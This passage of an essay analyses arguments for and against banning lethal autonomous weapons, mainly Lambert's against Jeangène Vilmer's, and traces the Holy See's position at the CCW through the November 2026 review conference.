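The other main objection is that a bomber crew at high altitude sees no faces either. Lambert accepts the comparison but says that autonomous weapons make things worse because, besides adding distance, they break the link between the attacker and the weapon. He finds something hypocritical in wanting to kill people without seeming to take part. But this repeats his responsibility argument. On compassion, the bomber and the autonomous drone are about equal, so the argument supports banning both or neither. It is stronger where robots would replace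 people who now meet the enemy or the population, such as infantry, checkpoint guards or an occupying army. Lambert worries particularly about the period after a war, when robots overhead could amount to a continuing occupation and keep people afraid. This is a good reason to restrict such uses, but not to ban robotic attacks on warships.

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say that it is an indignity to be killed by a machine. Lambert declines to rest his case on this, because napalm from a low-flying piloted jet respects human dignity just as little. This protects him from one of Jeangène Vilmer's best objections. Jeangène Vilmer asks about the dignity of the people whom a more accurate robot would have spared. He also says that a purist would have to find Guernica and Hiroshima more moral than a robot's attack on a ship in mid-ocean that killed no civilians, since humans decided on those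 bombings. Lambert makes no such claim, but he is not entirely consistent. He also writes that for a machine a person is "only a number", and he calls this reduction inhuman. This complaint about how the weapon treats its victims is difficult to distinguish from the dignity argument he declines to use.

### Political control and arms races

Lambert also fears that leaders will come to follow their machines. A commander who has repeatedly watched a system outperform his staff will find it hard to overrule, and may accept actions he would never otherwise have agreed to. Lambert compares this to high-frequency trading, where some governments have limited the speed of transactions. He adds that users who admire a system forget the assumptions behind it, and mentions risk programs that leave out catastrophic events because they are rare. He concludes that a machine may advise a political or military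 authority but never impose a decision on it.

In practice, a machine's advice can be hard to distinguish from a command. An officer who approves every target the software recommends has given up as much control as one who lets the weapon fire by itself. But a system that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under any definition in use, so the ban would not cover it. If the danger is that commanders defer to machines, states need rules for how commanders use all such systems, including time to examine a recommendation and a duty to record why they accepted it. The argument therefore gives only modest support to a ban on autonomous weapons alone.

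Lambert's argument about arms races supports a ban better. The knowledge to build armed robots is easy to find, many engineering teams could use it, and the robots may be small and cheap, so they would spread easily. Software also improves so quickly that no balance between rivals would last, and each state would have to keep spending to avoid falling behind. Rules about use do little to stop this, because a state may trust its neighbour to use robots lawfully and still feel it needs as many of them. States would therefore have to limit development or possession. However, cheap technology made from civilian parts is hard to inspect, and a ban without the main military powers would not slow the arms race between them.

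In his 2022 paper, Lambert argues that states would lose less than they think by forgoing autonomous weapons. He quotes General Vincent Desportes, who argued that technological superiority affects only the technical and tactical levels of war, while the operational, strategic and political levels determine who wins. The argument has some merit, but it will not reassure a government that expects a swarm of drones to destroy its air defences soon.

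Jeangène Vilmer counts arms races, accidents, hacking and a lower threshold for using force among the most serious arguments against autonomous weapons. He rejects the objection that they would make war more unequal. Armies have always looked for an advantage, he says, and a perfectly equal war might never end. Lambert also thinks that war is a search for asymmetry, but he concludes that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at will attack civilians instead. This danger is plausible, but remotely piloted drones create it too, and Lambert does not propose to ban them.

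### Whether to judge the weapon or its use

Jeangène Vilmer argues that the way people use a weapon usually matters more than the weapon itself. Most war crimes involve lawful weapons, and Kalashnikovs, grenades and machetes kill more people than the exotic weapons that ethicists discuss. A police officer can misuse a stun gun, while a soldier can use a lethal weapon properly. He makes exceptions for chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which he thinks cause problems however people use them.

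He therefore proposes a code of conduct. States would use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radar stations, so that the machine would never have to decide whether an ambulance had become a target. They would use these weapons where there are few civilians, such as at sea or under water, and not in towns. In cases of doubt, the weapon would stop and refer the decision to its superiors. A state would let the machine decide only when a human could not, for instance because there was no time or because communications had failed. Müller and Simpson (2015), in *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire*, also prefer regulation. *Multitudes*, the French journal that published the paper, said it did not share their optimism about achieving international regulation.

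The code answers much of Lambert's case by keeping the machine away from most of the judgments he thinks it cannot make, and from most of the people towards whom a soldier might show compassion. It is weaker on responsibility, since it does not stop a commander from blaming a malfunction, and it does nothing about an arms race. The rule about time could also become a large loophole, because as weapons get faster, humans will more often have no time to decide.

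Innovative weapons are the hardest case for a code about use. Jeangène Vilmer himself says that autonomous weapons cause concern because people no longer control their use. He expects that armies will never build weapons that program themselves and choose their own missions, because such weapons would have no military value. Lambert similarly said in 2017 that no responsible state would accept them. If they are right, armies would lose almost nothing under a ban. But armies might want something close to these weapons because, as Lambert pointed out in 2022, a system that learned quickly and without supervision could adapt to the enemy's reactions. A commander could promise to use such a system only against ships at sea, but he cannot be sure of keeping that promise if the system can change its own objectives or leave the area he set.

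## How the Holy See's position developed and what it owes to Lambert

The Holy See rejected letting machines make life-and-death decisions before the earliest known document connecting Lambert with its mission. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*, Archbishop Tomasi (2013) told the annual meeting of the CCW's parties that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgments about life and death. Most of his speech was about remotely piloted drones, and on autonomous weapons he supported only a mandate to start discussing them. He also wanted the people who decide on strikes to have "reasonable and sufficient time" to decide well. Neither the mission's 2016 definition of control nor Lambert's classification includes this condition.

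Tomasi went further in May 2014, in the speech that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. He said that machines programmed to obey the law of war could not replace people in decisions over life and death, because such decisions need compassion and insight, which he called "neither replaceable nor programmable". He cited the protocol on blinding lasers as an example of states acting in time. The Holy See had therefore reached its conclusion by 2014 but had given few reasons for it. Tomasi asserted, without explaining why, that moral reasoning is more than a collection of algorithms, and he did not define an autonomous weapon or meaningful human control.

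### What the mission added in 2015 and 2016

The mission's two papers supplied definitions and a theory of judgment based on prudence. The 2015 paper replaces Tomasi's claim of an accountability vacuum with the argument that someone is responsible but can hide behind a technical failure. Lambert later signed the same argument.

Much of the new material appears again in the reports that Lambert signed in 2017:

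| Subject | The mission's papers | Lambert's reports of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What a robot is | Sensors, processors and means of action; some robots exist only in networks (2015) | Sensors, processors and effectors; "bots" in cyberspace |
| Anthropological coherence | Devices meant to free people must not enslave them (2015) | Technology meant to serve people must not diminish them |
| The judge who humanises the law | Taken from Ricoeur and extended to doctors and officers (2015) | Taken from Ricoeur and extended to the well-trained soldier |
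| Admiration for machines | Trading programs that ignore very rare events (2015) | Risk programs that ignore very rare events |
| Machines that reprogram themselves | Genetic algorithms (2015 and 2016) | Genetic algorithms |
| The limits of formal logic | Deontic logic cannot replace a judge (2015 and 2016) | Deontic logic cannot fully model legal judgment |
| After a war | Robots hang over the defeated like a sword of Damocles (2015) | Robots continue the occupation from above |

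Some of these similarities prove little, since robotics textbooks commonly describe a robot as something that senses, computes and acts, and Catholic writers often draw on Ricoeur. It is harder to explain as coincidence that the mission and Lambert both extend what Ricoeur says about the judge to the soldier, or that both use financial software to show that people who admire a machine forget the assumptions behind it. Deontic logic, the formal logic of duties and permissions, is an unusual subject for a disarmament paper, and Lambert teaches logic. Genetic algorithms are also a slightly odd example, since by 2015 most people worried about learning machines would have thought first of neural networks.

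The 2015 paper also reads like advice to a government. It calls itself a "report", discusses what "the ethicist" will have to insist on, and concludes that the risks are serious enough that "we can envisage asking for" a prohibition, whereas a diplomat would probably have asked for one directly. The English has traces of French, such as "deresponsabilization" and "juste milieu", which would fit Lambert but also other people around the mission. Tomasi himself opened his 2013 speech in French.

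### Whether Lambert wrote the papers

The only evidence that Lambert was involved in the Holy See's 2015 and 2016 papers is their resemblance to his work. Neither paper names him, and the signed reports in the table came later. He could therefore have borrowed from the mission, whose staff could have given him the papers. But this wouldn't explain where the mission found a logician's arguments in 2015. Lambert also used the principle of anthropological coherence in an article that year, *Les robots, les hommes et la paix*. He was therefore working on the same question at the time, though the dates don't establish who had the idea first.

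The changing definitions are another reason to doubt that Lambert only borrowed from the mission. In 2015 the mission defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate. In 2016 it separated weapons that can reprogram themselves from those that cannot, and in 2017 Lambert turned this distinction into a full classification. The definitions look like the work of one person, or a few people who talked regularly, over two or three years.

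Lambert very probably supplied much of the substance of both the 2015 and 2016 papers. He may have drafted them himself, or Abi Ghanem or a colleague may have written them from his notes and explanations. The 2015 paper's academic tone makes it more likely that he drafted most of that one. The 2016 paper is shorter and ends with a direct appeal to the CCW, so a diplomat may at least have finished it. Only a draft or a letter from the mission's files could confirm Lambert's role.

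### Sentences that reached the conference room

The evidence is better from 2017 on, because official statements share sentences with a report that Lambert signed. In his longest report he writes that the "disappearance or concealment of the human agent" is a problem for the foundation of law and the ethics of responsibility. The Holy See's statement to the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts in November 2017, quoted in Mauri's *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes the same point in nearly identical words. Lambert was a delegate at that session.

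The "rigidly or randomly" sentence appears in Lambert's report, the 2017 editorial and Archbishop Jurkovič's speech of April 2018. Abi Ghanem and Saldi took so many other sentences from the report that they were almost certainly summarising Lambert. Some of the English wording may be Abi Ghanem's, since he translated the report. Even so, the sentence is the best evidence that the Holy See used Lambert's arguments in Geneva, because it appears in a text under his name.

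De La Rochefoucauld's introduction to the Holy See's documents also resembles Lambert's text. She ends it as he ends his longest report, with the rule that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects and the verdict that LAWS contradict this rule. She probably took the passage from him, since his reports open the volume in which her introduction appears.

### A legal basis for a moral objection

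In 2016 the Holy See asked the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons, and in October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still listed it among 30 states that wanted a prohibition. Diego Mauri, a jurist at the University of Florence who was in the 2017 delegation with Lambert, looked for a legal basis for the demand. Many critics object that today's machines cannot apply humanitarian law. Mauri points out that this objection no longer holds once machines apply the law as well as people do.

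The Holy See would object to an autonomous weapon killing an enemy soldier even if the soldier was a lawful target, the weapon followed every rule, and its commander accepted responsibility. Its objection is that no person controlled that particular decision to kill. Mauri admits that the appeal to compassion has no legal force by itself, since even a human soldier has no legal duty to spare a lawful target.

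He therefore turns to the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, the principles of international law still protect civilians and combatants where the written laws of war are incomplete. Those principles come from established custom, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience". Mauri argues that the clause can do more than guide the interpretation of other rules, and that the Holy See is well placed to press for this reading.

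Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that existing rules already cover these weapons, so the clause has no gap to fill. It is also hard to establish what the public conscience requires. Abi Ghanem and Saldi warned in 2017 that the robotisation of war could weaken the "conscience publique". In a 2024 statement the Holy See described that April's Vienna conference on regulating autonomous weapons as a sign that this conscience was growing, but the people who attend such a conference don't represent the public as a whole. The clause may help states justify a treaty they already want, but it is unlikely to persuade the others to support one.

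Mauri cites Lambert's 2017 report when he sets out which weapons are under human control. He counts a supervised weapon as uncontrolled if it acts too fast for anyone to stop it, which corrects a flaw in the mission's 2016 conditions. He limits his argument to weapons that attack people, not those that attack objects such as incoming missiles. The Holy See made a similar distinction in 2026.

### From a ban to a moratorium and a treaty

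In August 2021 the mission raised a newer danger, warning that swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones working without direct human supervision could misidentify targets in cities because of biases learned from limited data (Catholic Review, 2021). Lambert had written about swarms and badly guided learning in 2017, but these worries were common by 2021, so the overlap is weak evidence that he contributed to the warning.

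That December the Holy See submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), to the treaty's Sixth Review Conference. The title marks a change of approach. The 2016 title included the word "prohibition", while "normative and operational framework" came from the experts' own mandate and could include regulation as well as bans. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reported that the Holy See was disappointed with the experts' minimal progress and wanted a legally binding instrument. The Holy See also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence that year.

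Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Archbishop Balestrero, Nwachukwu's successor, asked the experts to give priority to both prohibition and regulation. In August the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. A moratorium is temporary, so it commits states to less than a permanent ban would, but it can cover every weapon in the category while they negotiate which ones to ban permanently.

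Monsignor Daniel Pacho asked for an immediate moratorium in February 2026, this time at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate and long-deadlocked body in Geneva. According to Crux (2026), he warned that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgment disappears along with "the burden of responsibility". The month before, the Pentagon had announced a strategy to use more AI and autonomy. In May, Pope Leo XIV put the position into an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the encyclical's demand that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

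Some of these statements fit Lambert's philosophy well. In March 2024 Balestrero called machines "objects and not subjects" that nobody can hold accountable, drawing the same distinction between things and persons that Lambert took from Kant. But many Catholic philosophers would say the same, and none of the quoted passages mentions Lambert.

Tomasi's wording from 2014 is easier to trace. He said that moral reasoning and ethical decision-making are more than a collection of algorithms. Catholic News Agency quotes almost the same sentence from a 2021 Holy See statement, and Pacho's speech repeats part of it. Tomasi also feared that these weapons might "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare", a phrase Pope Francis later used at the UN General Assembly in 2020, as Catholic Review reported. The most lasting language in the Holy See's position therefore comes from a speech that no evidence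 connects with Lambert.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts held their last session before the Convention's Seventh Review Conference from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a final report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report heavily watered down and blames those two countries; Løvold favours a treaty. On 30 October Pope Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his view that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Lambert's case against innovative machines rests on the same preference.

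At the conference the Holy See submitted another working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its call for a moratorium with a specific prohibition on weapons that target people or that users can expect to cause accidental human casualties. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) adds that a binding treaty would contain this prohibition and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended a similar division in 2021, but it also wanted to ban all unpredictable autonomous weapons.

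The Holy See's permanent ban would now depend on whom a weapon might hurt. It would cover the frozen munition over a village, which Lambert's ban on innovative robots would have missed, because users can expect that munition to hit civilians by mistake. A weapon that reprogrammed itself but targeted only unmanned drones over an empty ocean might fall outside the permanent ban, although Lambert would have forbidden it in all cases. The Holy See's position is thus surprisingly close to the code of conduct that Jeangène Vilmer proposed as an alternative to prohibition. It is unclear how the Holy See's wording applies to a crewed tank.

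Lambert's influence is more plausible in the Holy See's reasons. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See argued that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can exercise, which is essentially the 2015 argument about prudence. It also warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and cause uncontrollable escalation. Lambert had warned in 2022 about machines that react to one another, but so had others, and no document links his paper to the Holy See's warning.

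Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned the rights of observers. By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states were willing to do so in one year.

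Løvold describes how the majority gave way during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both had been removed by half past three. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

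The Holy See got neither the moratorium it wanted nor a mandate to negotiate a treaty. As a full party to the CCW, it could have blocked the weak text, but that would have left the CCW with no decision. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to make them elsewhere. The Holy See would have no vote in the UN General Assembly, but it could join a separate treaty conference, as it did when states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW.
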